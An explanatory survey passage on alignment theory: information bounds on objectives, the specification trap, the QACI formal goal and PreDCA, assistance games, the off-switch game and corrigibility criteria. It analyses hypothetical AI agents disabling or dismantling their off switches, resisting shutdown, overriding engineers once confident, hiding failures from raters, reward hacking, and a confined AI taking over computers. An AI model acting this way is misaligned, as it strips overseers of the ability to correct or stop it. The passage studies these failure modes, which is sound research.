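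This matches the rise in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but it does not locate the peak. The proof also depends on the errors being independent of the true reward, so it shows only that some low-information proxies are useful. A company would still have to find a safe λ for its own proxy.

Limiting optimisation also limits what the agent can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep updating the objective while the agent works. Designers could comment on what they see, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. This might greatly reduce the information designers must supply. In the toy case, they need 2.3 million bits because they must specify a good choice for each of a million labels. A designer who could wait until the label was known would have to specify only one choice, for which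 the bound is 2.3 bits. This works only if the agent does nothing irreversible before the designer has answered.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Continual feedback has drawbacks of its own, since people and AI systems have to communicate until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds on how much communication this takes. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which scores the states of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other, except with a small probability δ.

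For some choices of objectives and starting beliefs, every possible procedure needs at least a constant times

M N² log₂(1/ε) bits.

Suppose nine engineers and a coding agent have to agree on five objectives, such as speed and security, to within 0.01. The bound is then 5 × 100 × 6.6, or about 3,300 bits, though this is only a rough scale because the theorem does not specify the constant. With a million objectives, it would be about 660 million bits, still only 83 megabytes. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this bound supports that conclusion only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example one for every possible state of the world.

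The factor of N² is less well supported than the factor of M. An earlier version of the paper, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves the bound with a case in which each agent holds a private number and the objective depends on the sum. The proof counts the bits for each pair of agents separately. But one agent could collect all the numbers and send back the total, which takes about 2N messages instead of N². Adding engineers may therefore require less extra communication than the formula implies.

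Other bounds grow with D, the number of states. One of them covers agents who first work out a shared set of starting beliefs and then use it to reach agreement, with each bit of a message changing the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. If ν measures how far apart their beliefs were at the start, they need at least a constant times

M N² (Dν + log₂(1/ε)) bits

in the worst case. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a program give about a billion states. With ν at 0.1, Dν is then over 100 million, compared with 6.6 for log₂(1/ε). Each further fact doubles D. Agreement is still possible in principle, because Nayebi also gives a procedure that takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. But these agents have unlimited computing power, and agents without it can do much worse. When agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, the number of samples can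 grow exponentially with D, because they may disagree only about a state that is very rare.

This last result shows only that sampling can miss rare states, though Nayebi concludes from it that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Agents whose starting beliefs differ by so little already agree almost exactly on the average score. A missed state does damage if it is disastrous even when rare, or if optimisation makes it common, as happened with the patches that removed a safety check. Whether either happens depends on the system and its task.

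All the lower bounds describe worst cases. They show that no procedure of the relevant kind is efficient for every set of objectives, but a particular company's objectives may be much easier to handle. For instance, a program's running time may depend on only a few of those thirty facts. To take advantage of this, Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values, exploiting the structure of the task, and concentrating oversight on the states where mistakes would be most serious. One candidate for such a small set is corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction.

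Agreement also differs from being right, since the engineers and the agent may all have missed the same bug.

### Whether pretraining has already supplied the bits

In the theorems, it doesn't matter where the bits come from. During pretraining, before any tuning, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people want. This has led to a dispute over whether designers still need to supply much information themselves.

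People who think a safe objective can contain little information accept that human values may be large, complex and easy to get wrong. But if those values can be worked out from the training text, a pretrained network may already represent them. Designers would then need only a short message, or pointer, that picks out the values from everything else the network has learned. At 16 bits per token, 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, roughly 200 million times the 2.3 million bits in the example above.

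Opponents answer that a pointer is an index into a set of possibilities that something first had to narrow down. The lower bound on information applies to the whole process, including pretraining. Supporters agree but reply that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

The two positions are compatible, because information adds up in a simple way:

I(r*; text and pointer) = I(r*; text) + I(r*; pointer | text).

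The last term is the information the pointer adds for someone who already has the text. The bound applies to the total, but designers have to supply only this last term. If the text leaves a million equally likely candidates for r*, a 20-bit pointer is enough to pick one out.

It is harder to tell whether designers can produce those 20 bits. People's comparisons may fit several candidates equally well, such as "what people want" and "what people praise". The text may not be enough to identify the right one either, since it records what people wrote, including flattery and mistakes.

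The curves that Gao and colleagues measured offer some evidence for each view. The initial rise took at most 100,000 labels, which suggests that pretraining had supplied much of the information needed. The later fall suggests that the labels had not specified the objective precisely enough for harder optimisation. Even a network that represents people's values accurately may not pursue them. Some proposals for formal goals also use pointers, which define what to pursue by referring to a person or a process instead of listing values.

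### The specification trap

A philosophical argument against fixed objectives comes from Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*. It combines three older problems.

David Hume observed that facts alone do not establish what ought to be done. When an engineer prefers patch A, the recorded choice is the same whether they value maintainable code, are copying a colleague, have misread the patch or want to influence what the agent does next.

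Isaiah Berlin held that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. A content moderation system has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and in Berlin's view these have no correct weights. Developers can keep the objectives separate, but the system must still choose one action, which favours some objectives over others.

The third problem is that a system's own operation can change what its objective means. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem, after a puzzle in early AI research about which facts an action leaves unchanged. Developers writing a specification might use "transparency" to mean giving clear explanations. Once the system can give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, "transparency" could mean either clarity or accuracy, and the original specification does not distinguish them. A coding agent could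 run into the same problem with "safe". A log message that is harmless when engineers read it may be dangerous when another AI system treats it as an instruction.

Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Collecting more choices records people's conflicting values without resolving them. Keeping several objectives separate assumes that each keeps its meaning. Collecting new judgements later does not help if people still express them in the old terms. The trap arises when a specification is closed, meaning that it no longer updates in response to the process it governs. Spizzirri does not claim to prove that every closed specification must fail, and accepts that they are often adequate for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring. An agent that speeds up one program under an engineer's supervision would probably count as such a tool.

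Updating a specification does not remove all three problems, however. Hume's gap between facts and values remains, because later feedback only adds facts about people's choices. Developers still have to add a premise about whose judgement counts, whether or not the objective is fixed. Values also still conflict, and a system whose objective can be updated must still choose one action. If Berlin is right, a complete ranking of outcomes is impossible, but developers who only want to forbid a few disasters do not need one.

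The argument from changing circumstances gives a better reason to keep a specification open, and it is consistent with the toy case, where waiting for the label reduced the bound from millions of bits to 2.3. But an instruction with fixed wording, such as "Follow the company's current security policy", can require different things as the policy changes. If such an instruction counts as an open specification, developers have to decide which sources of change to trust, and an agent that can influence those sources may be able to steer its own objective.

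The empirical support for the argument is also indirect. Spizzirri cites a 2025 finding by Lynch and colleagues that agentic frontier models pursued misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations had suggested. Closed specifications could explain this, but so could objectives that were wrong from the start or training that failed to instil the right ones. New feedback can also make an objective worse, as users' ratings may have done in the GPT-4o update.

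## Formal goals: defining what to pursue in mathematics

A word such as "safe" can come to mean something different as a system grows more capable. Leake's remedy is a goal with no such words in it. Writing as carado (2023), in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, Leake divided the programme into two parts:

- Build a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it.
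- Design an AI that takes a formal goal as its input and chooses actions that pursue it.

Defining a goal and making a system pursue it correspond to outer and inner alignment. Leake had just founded Orthogonal, a non-profit in Europe, to work on both. Researchers still lack a method for making a trained system pursue a given goal, and Leake asked anyone with ideas for one to keep them private, since the same method would work for a bad goal. The public work is therefore almost all about the goal.

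### Eventual and continuous alignment

A formal goal is a fixed mathematical object, so it determines which action scores highest, just as an equation determines its solution. Two very different systems that maximised it perfectly would achieve the same score. People could therefore ask whether maximising the goal leads to good outcomes without knowing what kind of AI will maximise it or how that AI will later change itself. This is the programme's main attraction for Leake, who expects AI systems to improve suddenly and redesign themselves.

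The answer holds only for sufficiently capable systems. Leake calls a goal eventually aligned if there is some capability level c* such that outcomes are good whenever a system at or above that level pursues the goal. Learned reward models tend to fail in the opposite direction, because they stop being useful when optimised too far.

Continuous alignment means that outcomes are also good before the system reaches c*. Suppose a coding agent's goal is to do whatever its engineers would approve of after a year's thought. A very capable agent would work out that they want to keep the customer database. A weaker one might delete it before realising this. Leake suggests that developers might achieve continuous alignment by controlling the order in which a system gains its abilities, but lists the problem as unsolved.

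### How QACI defines a goal

Leake's main candidate for a formal goal is the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* develops it step by step in a conversation between fictional characters, and Leake and Persson give the full mathematics.

Before anyone launches the AI, an engineer generates a random file, perhaps several gigabytes long, and reads it. The file is noise, so she does nothing. But if it had contained a question, she would have spent about a week answering it and stored the answer. That hypothetical answer defines the formal goal. That week ends before the AI starts, so the AI cannot change the answer by deceiving her, as it might if it could ask her questions directly.

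The mathematical version cannot use the words "engineer", "file" or "week". It begins with a program that runs every possible computation, on the assumption that one of these computations is our universe. Leake uses a quantum version of this program because an ordinary one might take exponentially long to simulate quantum physics. Each hypothesis specifies how a universe starts and develops, and where in it the relevant data are.

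The next step is to find the random file. Let ω be the complete state of a world at one moment and b the contents of the file. Leake's first measure of how easily b can be found in ω is

Σ 2^(−length of f), summed over all programs f with f(ω) = b.

Leake leaves the exact weighting open, but a common choice is to give a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). A program could contain a copy of the file and print it, whatever the world looked like. For a one-gigabyte file, that program would be about 8 billion bits long and have a weight of 2^(−8,000,000,000). A program that instead describes which computer to read and how to read its memory might take 10,000 bits, giving it a far larger weight of 2^(−10,000). The file must be large and random to keep the first kind of program this long. A short file would also turn up by chance all over the universe.

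Replacing the file requires a second program. The first program, f, now splits the world into the file b and everything else, τ. The second, g, puts a world together from τ and any file of the same length. Inserting a question b′ gives the hypothetical world

ω′ = g(b′, τ),

and f must find b′ when it examines ω′. This condition is too weak by itself, since g could insert the question and remove the engineer. Leake and Persson therefore favour pairs of programs whose hypothetical worlds share as much of their past as possible with the real one. They also favour programs that run quickly.

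The AI then has to find her answer in the future of ω′. Almost any string of bits exists somewhere, so a genuine answer carries a signature, a long code calculated from its contents. The definition uses the earliest matching states, because a later AI might fill the universe with signed answers that suited its own goals. Leake and Persson assume a signature that people can compute but the AI and the locating programs cannot. They suggest one that requires a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary hardware, but don't construct one.

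Two more files help to identify the right world, one from before the random file and one from after it but before the launch. They might contain a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and an explanation of QACI. Requiring the question to come before the later file places the whole interval in the AI's past.

### From an answer to an action

The hypothetical question reads something like "return a good scoring function over actions". The engineer answers in a formal mathematical language, and an answer counts only if it evaluates to a function s that gives every possible action a score from 0 to 1. The overall score of an action a is then

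S(a) = Σ w(h) × [average of s(a) over the answers found under h],

where h runs over the hypotheses and w(h) is the weight of each. Because the formula averages the answers within each hypothesis, a world where the question is easy to find does not lose weight just because the answer is hard to find.

A week is probably too short to decide what an extremely powerful AI should do. The engineer can therefore return an expression that sends herself a new question along with her notes. The next hypothetical week starts from the same moment as the first, so she doesn't grow older, and she can arrange thousands of such weeks in sequence or in parallel. She can also write an expression that performs an enormous calculation and passes the result to her next week, which in effect gives her a computer of unlimited power.

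The AI only has to find one action with a high S(a), output it and stop. The action might be a single Linux command, and Leake expects a capable AI to choose one that builds and starts a better AI. Earlier versions of QACI scored whole worlds. Orthogonal's researchers switched to scoring actions partly so that a weaker system could produce something less drastic, such as written advice.

This design depends on confining the AI. Its goal includes nothing about side effects, so it would take over every computer on Earth if that helped it find a higher-scoring action. Leake says the AI must have no way to affect the world except through its output. A commenter on the dialogue objected that an AI under such tight constraints might have to be strongly superintelligent to be useful. They would prefer a system whose abilities people could increase gradually, and only as far as necessary.

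### Extrapolated volition and PreDCA

QACI resembles coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together, to the extent that their wishes would agree. Yudkowsky described this goal in ordinary language, and Leake considers QACI an implementation of it because the linked weeks let someone reflect for as long as she needs.

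The main difference is that Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the wishes of humanity as a whole, while QACI starts from those of one person or a small group. Leake expects a reasonable person to ask for a process in which everyone can reflect on their values and settle conflicts, instead of fixing her current tastes forever, but nothing in the mathematics requires her to do so.

Leake got the idea of pointing to someone in the AI's past from Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). PreDCA looks for the person herself, as a program the universe is running, and infers what she wants. The underlying theory comes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which uses hypotheses about both physical states and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a universe carries out.

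In the detection step, an agent counts as a precursor of the AI if it could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently. The classification step separates human precursors from animals, earlier AIs and anything hostile. PreDCA discards any hypothesis that contains a hostile precursor, such as an alien running a simulation to mislead the AI. In the assistance step, the AI maximises a combination of the human precursors' utility functions.

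To infer a utility function U, PreDCA asks how well the person's behaviour serves it compared with random behaviour:

g(U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as she does).

The probability that U is really hers is proportional to 2^(g(U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Here are some made-up figures for an engineer who has made 100 yes-or-no choices:

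| Possible goal | Random policies that do as well | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make programs fast and correct | 1 in 2⁵⁰ | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Make programs slow and wrong | Nearly all | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Make exactly these 100 choices | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The formula favors the sensible goal by a wide margin. It can therefore distinguish an engineer who chooses what she wants from one who chooses the opposite of what she wants, which comparisons alone cannot do. This relies on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. A consistent bias, such as a weakness for long explanations, could still look like part of her goal.

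One critic also noticed that if a person makes enough choices, a description of her brain is shorter than a list of those choices. "Do exactly what this brain would do" might then account for her choices more concisely than any ordinary goal, and an AI that adopted it would learn nothing about what she was trying to achieve.

Kosoy named several weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have conceptual holes, and she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. Once the AI was confident that it had identified its precursors, it would defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions required. The underlying theory also has a monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. This seems to conflict with ordinary human preferences, since most people think it would be better not to run a computation that amounts to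 great suffering. Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the formalism and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

QACI doesn't have to define a person or infer her utility function. Leake chose to locate data because a copy of a file is easier to define exactly than an agent is. But QACI then has to define what it means to replace the file without changing anything else.

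### Pursuing a goal that nobody can compute

No computer could run every possible universe to find out what an engineer would have written. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an early version of the proposal, acknowledges that the expression is highly uncomputable. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues that this objection misses the purpose of a formal goal, which only has to refer to what people value. A sufficiently capable AI will learn about those values as part of learning about the world, and can then estimate them by whatever method works best.

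People often refer to things they cannot calculate or define. Someone can speak of "the contents of that box" without knowing what is inside. Leake points out that a question about what a friend is thinking could be phrased as a calculation starting from the beginning of the universe. Nobody could carry out that calculation, but anyone who knew the friend could make a reasonable guess at the answer.

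Optimising software is similar. "The fastest program that gives the same output as f" is a definite target that no general method can find, yet coding agents make progress towards it. But they can time each attempt, whereas the company could test only some of the AI's predictions about the engineer. It could give her real questions for real weeks, but it could not test predictions about thousands of linked weeks that never happened.

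The pointer argument therefore answers the claim that an uncomputable goal is useless. It does not show that the AI's estimates will be good enough or that the expression refers to the right thing. *The formal goal is a pointer* accepts the risk that the expression refers to the wrong thing, in which case an AI that found the error would still pursue whatever the expression did refer to.

A critic replying to the essay raised the problem of continuous alignment again, asking how the AI would avoid a catastrophic mistake while it was too weak to understand the goal but confident enough to act on it. The essay's author replied that human evil comes mostly from overconfidence, which people acquired through unusual evolutionary pressures, and that an AI would probably be more rational for its level of intelligence. The author was only 60 per cent confident in this and would not stake the future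 on it. The critic answered that an AI trained alongside other agents might acquire similar habits. The author also suggested adapting Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, which she proposed to prevent catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance, but did not work out how to adapt it.

### Finding the wrong file or the wrong world

S(a) includes every hypothesis that fits the data, so some of its weight will go to the wrong places. Leake distinguishes naive errors, where a program happens to find a match in random data, from adversarial ones, where someone has planted the match. She hopes naive errors will cancel out.

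To see when they would, take two actions, A and B. Suppose the correct hypotheses have 10 per cent of the weight and give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5, which puts A ahead by 0.05. The other 90 per cent is spread evenly over 10,000 wrong hypotheses, whose scores are independent and random between 0 and 1. Together they typically change the difference between A and B by about 0.004, so A wins. But if an adversary controls 6 per cent of the total weight and always gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0, B gains 0.06 and wins.

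Even naive errors may not cancel out. The weights favour short programs, so a few wrong hypotheses could have most of the influence. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* warns that details of how programs are encoded might dominate the result. The more actions an AI searches, the more chances it also has to find a bad one that the errors happen to favour.

Adversaries might exploit the prior, which is the weight the AI gives each hypothesis before considering any evidence. Some very simple universe could contain intelligent beings who realised that an AI elsewhere would rely on such a prior. They could run simulations of our world, or fill their own world with matching files, to influence the AI's choice. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a random process may also produce any given file in some branches. Leake wanted a physicist to check whether a hostile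 superintelligence could use this to forge the engineer's file.

Leake's defences are partial. Favouring the earliest matching states excludes many later forgeries, and the two identifying files narrow down the possible worlds. A bargaining rule that limits what adversaries gain from threats could also replace the simple average of the scores. Leake also hopes that the engineer will work out a good decision theory during the hypothetical weeks, but this is somewhat circular, because the AI has to find the engineer before it can use the engineer's decision theory.

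The prior also involves choices with no clear right answer. Leake gives the nth step of the universal computation a weight proportional to 1/n². Weights of 1/2ⁿ would make even the thousandth step negligible, at about 10^(−301) rather than one in a million. Other slowly shrinking weights would work as well, and Leake chose 1/n² because it was simple and she had to choose something. If the best action depends on that choice, the promise that the goal has one correct answer is less useful than it sounds.

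### Bad answers and the limits of formal ethics

Even if the AI finds the right engineer, she might have an accident, lose interest or make a mistake. If each week has a 1 per cent chance of failure, a chain of 1,000 weeks succeeds about 0.004 per cent of the time. Leake proposes running several copies of each week and letting the engineer in the next week ignore any that failed. With three independent copies, the chance that all three fail in a given week is one in a million, so the whole chain fails about 0.1 per cent of the time.

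Redundancy works for failures that are independent and easy to recognise, but if the engineer has a mistaken view of ethics, every copy of her shares it. On reading a question where there should have been noise, she would also realise that she was part of a hypothetical scenario. Leake thinks some people would take this calmly and still do the work. Another unsolved problem on Leake's list is that someone in the hypothetical world might launch a dangerous AI before the week ended.

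The choice of person also matters. The critic of *The formal goal is a pointer* asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, had the wrong values or would have avoided disaster with more intelligence and time to think. The author was 60 per cent confident that nearly everyone would converge on similar values if they were rational enough. The critic doubted that people should trust even themselves with so much power, because values that work in ordinary society may change in someone who controls the future. The critic proposed designing a social process that most people could justifiably trust and pointing the AI at that instead.

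QACI could in principle accommodate this, since the engineer can consult others or define such a process in her answer. But she would decide whether to do so, and the critic worried about giving one person that decision.

Other readers of Orthogonal's plan doubted that ethics can be put into mathematics. One argued that moral judgement depends on recognising fuzzy patterns that no simple formula can capture, and another gave the example of a robot rescuing someone from a burning house. This objection is weaker against QACI than against a goal that tries to define goodness directly, because QACI's mathematics has to pick out a person, who can use her fuzzy judgement as usual. Her answer must be a formula, but the formula can consist of instructions to describe each action to another copy of her and record the score that copy gives it.

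This leaves some philosophical commitments in place. QACI still gives every action a single number, so anyone who thinks that some values cannot share a scale will object to it as they would to an ordinary reward function. *The formal goal is a pointer* predicts that the AI will handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility. The critic replied that some moral theories reject expected utility, and that philosophers disagree about how to weigh even the theories that accept it.

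### What exists in 2026

QACI is only a definition, and apparently nobody has built or tested it. Leake and Persson believed that their version contained most of the critical details, but it assumes several functions that someone would still have to construct. They give no proof that the expression identifies the right engineer or that maximising it would lead to good outcomes, so even the argument that the goal is eventually aligned is informal.

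Leake announced the organisation in *Orthogonal* and expected significant progress within months to years. Orthogonal does not appear to have published an update on QACI in 2025 or 2026, and its donation page repeats the founding announcement.

Kosoy's programme is active, but its recent work is mostly on more basic questions. She leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which aims for a mathematical theory of agents that would let researchers prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy names a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate for such a method. She lists the group's main topics as how learning algorithms exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact. CORAL then consisted of Kosoy and Alexander Appel and had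 spent about $400,000 in a year. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher but did not get it.

CORAL has funding until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026), an Israeli organisation that gives it administrative support. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory includes Kosoy's paper "Ambiguous Online Learning".

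## Formal models of an AI that defers to people

QACI and PreDCA are attempts to define what an AI should pursue before anyone starts it. Other researchers formalise the relation between the AI and the person it works for. Their models describe how the AI should act when it does not know the person's objective. Designers don't have to write that objective down, but they still have to describe how the person's behaviour depends on it.

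### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined the basic model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and an AI act in the same environment, and the game specifies:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- a set of reward parameters θ, which only the person observes
- a reward R(s, h, a; θ) for the person's action h and the AI's action a in state s, which both players receive
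- a prior probability for each starting state and each θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ.

Both players try to maximise the expected discounted total of R. For the coding agent, θ might describe how much an engineer cares about speed, readability and old plug-ins. Because the engineer and the agent share a reward, both gain when she acts in ways that reveal θ and the agent learns it.

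The agent learns by Bayes' rule, using a model of how the engineer would act under each θ. Suppose it starts with even odds that she cares about readable names. An engineer who cares would rename the agent's terse variables 80 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't would rename them 20 per cent of the time. If she renames them, the probability that she cares rises to 80 per cent.

An agent tuned with a reward model can score well by hiding its failures from raters. In an assistance game, deceiving the engineer does not by itself raise the agent's score, because the score depends on the engineer's preferences (θ) and on what actually happened.

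The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his proposal for safe AI on this model. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. He calls such systems "provably beneficial", where a machine is beneficial to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve our objectives. The proof concerns optimal solutions of the game, in which the AI defers to the person and asks permission. It applies to a real AI only if the AI comes close to solving the game and its prior and model of the person are accurate.

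### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces deference to a single decision. An AI is considering an action worth U to a person. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch, and she receives U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the coding agent has a patch that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the engineer can tell which:

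| Agent's choice | Good patch | Bad patch | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the engineer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is better than acting by 4, because the engineer blocks the bad patches. In general, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

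min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}.

In the example, this is min{6, 4} = 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

The agent gains from deferring only if the engineer's decision carries information about U. If she approved 60 per cent of patches at random, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 the agent expects from acting. An AI that treats presses of its off switch as random therefore has no reason to preserve the switch.

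If she misjudges a patch with probability e, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. The agent's own best guess is also wrong 40 per cent of the time, so it defers only to someone who errs less often than it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, giving the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

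They model an imperfect person as allowing an action with probability σ(U/β), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and β measures how erratic she is. With β = 5, she misjudges patches worth ±10 about 12 per cent of the time and patches worth ±1 about 45 per cent of the time, so she errs most often when little is at stake. Mistakes in reviewing software don't reliably follow this pattern, since a missing lock can be both disastrous and hard to see. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the AI's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

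### Deference fades as the AI learns

As the agent grows more confident, it has less to gain from asking. If a patch is good with probability p, acting yields 10(2p − 1) and deferring yields 10(p − e):

| Chance that the patch is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring wins if the engineer errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
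| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

An AI that is certain of U defers only to a person who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person is boundedly rational, the AI leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent with another way to learn what the engineer wants may prefer to disable its switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Suppose the engineer errs 10 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth 5, and the agent could settle the question without error by studying her past decisions. That would be worth 6 minus any loss from doing the study, so it is better than deferring if the loss is less than 1.

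The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Supporters of assistance games reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correction, so it would be right to override a mistaken engineer. Critics answer that this assumes the agent has learned correctly, and people wanted an off switch largely in case it had not.

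Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour people like but certain about making paperclips. Uncertainty about θ helps only if the objectives the AI considers include the correct one.

### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove an AI's incentive to obey. With Carey's numbers, the coding agent chooses between a safe change worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if the database is a test copy and −50 if it holds live customer data. Let θ be 0 for a test copy and 1 for live data, so that the risky change is worth 2 − 52θ. The two cases are equally likely, and the engineer knows θ.

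In one case in ten, the reward in the agent's code has a sign error and is written as 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent then values the risky change at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it makes the change regardless of what it believes about θ or what the engineer recommends. The agent is faulty and the data is live 5 per cent of the time, and the loss is then 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value, and the engineer's instructions cannot make up for it, because the other cases are worth at most 2 each.

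Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent values shutdown at 0. The theorem about deference is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that the AI has correct beliefs about the reward. A wrong prior can have the same effect as the sign error.

Carey compares this with an agent that developers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The engineer orders the safe change, then orders a shutdown if the agent starts the risky one. This yields 1 when the agent works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Developers need to get only one small module right, instead of a whole prior and reward function. But if the agent can avoid the state in which the instruction takes effect, the faulty version does so and the loss returns.

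Rewarding the agent for shutting down causes another problem, since a large enough reward makes a properly working agent shut down too. Under a proposal called utility indifference, developers could try to give an agent that shuts down exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. In Carey's simple version, small incentives then determine whether the agent accepts shutdown. If avoiding the off switch would slightly reduce its reward, it accepts shutdown, but if dismantling the switch would free some useful computing power, it dismantles the switch.

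Researchers have offered partial replies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would treat a shutdown request as a credible signal and revise its beliefs about what happens if it continues. The paper accepts that an agent badly confused about human preferences might not, as in Carey's case. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) considers errors in the AI's model of the person and proves that an AI does better if it misses hints the person intended than if it finds hints where there were none. Developers who are unsure how an engineer communicates therefore have some reason to make the agent read her edits literally.

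The shared prior remains a strong assumption. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also makes this assumption, but says it is unlikely to hold in practice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still relies on a prior that both players know.

### Building houses for someone else

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested the approach in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An AI assistant helps a person build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point each time a block is correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 point for each incorrect placement or removal.

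With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. One neural network predicts the intended block at each location and the person's next move, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before it acts.

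The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Simulated people that just maximised their reward built much faster than real ones and predicted their actions badly. Networks that imitated recordings of five human players predicted well but built too slowly, because their errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning gave roughly human speed and good predictions. With this simulated builder, the researchers compared their assistant with one that they had trained to imitate a human expert:

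| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained with AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When the assistant built a wall too high and a player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

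The experiment shows that developers can find good, though not provably optimal, strategies for a large assistance game. It measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The researchers did not compare the assistant with one trained by full reward-model tuning, which they considered hard to apply to the game. They also drew the training and test houses from the same dataset, so the prior was about right and the experiment did not test the main objections, which concern wrong priors.

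Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a coding assistant could learn in the same way, with θ as a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the user would not notice, but only those the tests cover. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also adapts assistance games to language-model agents. It represents the user's intent in ordinary language and uses the game to decide when the agent should ask for clarification.

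### Corrigibility as the target

Deference in these games is a by-product of uncertainty. Other researchers specify it directly, using five criteria for a corrigible agent that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015:

1. It shuts down when asked.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from shutting it down.
3. It has no incentive to cause its own shutdown.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
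5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

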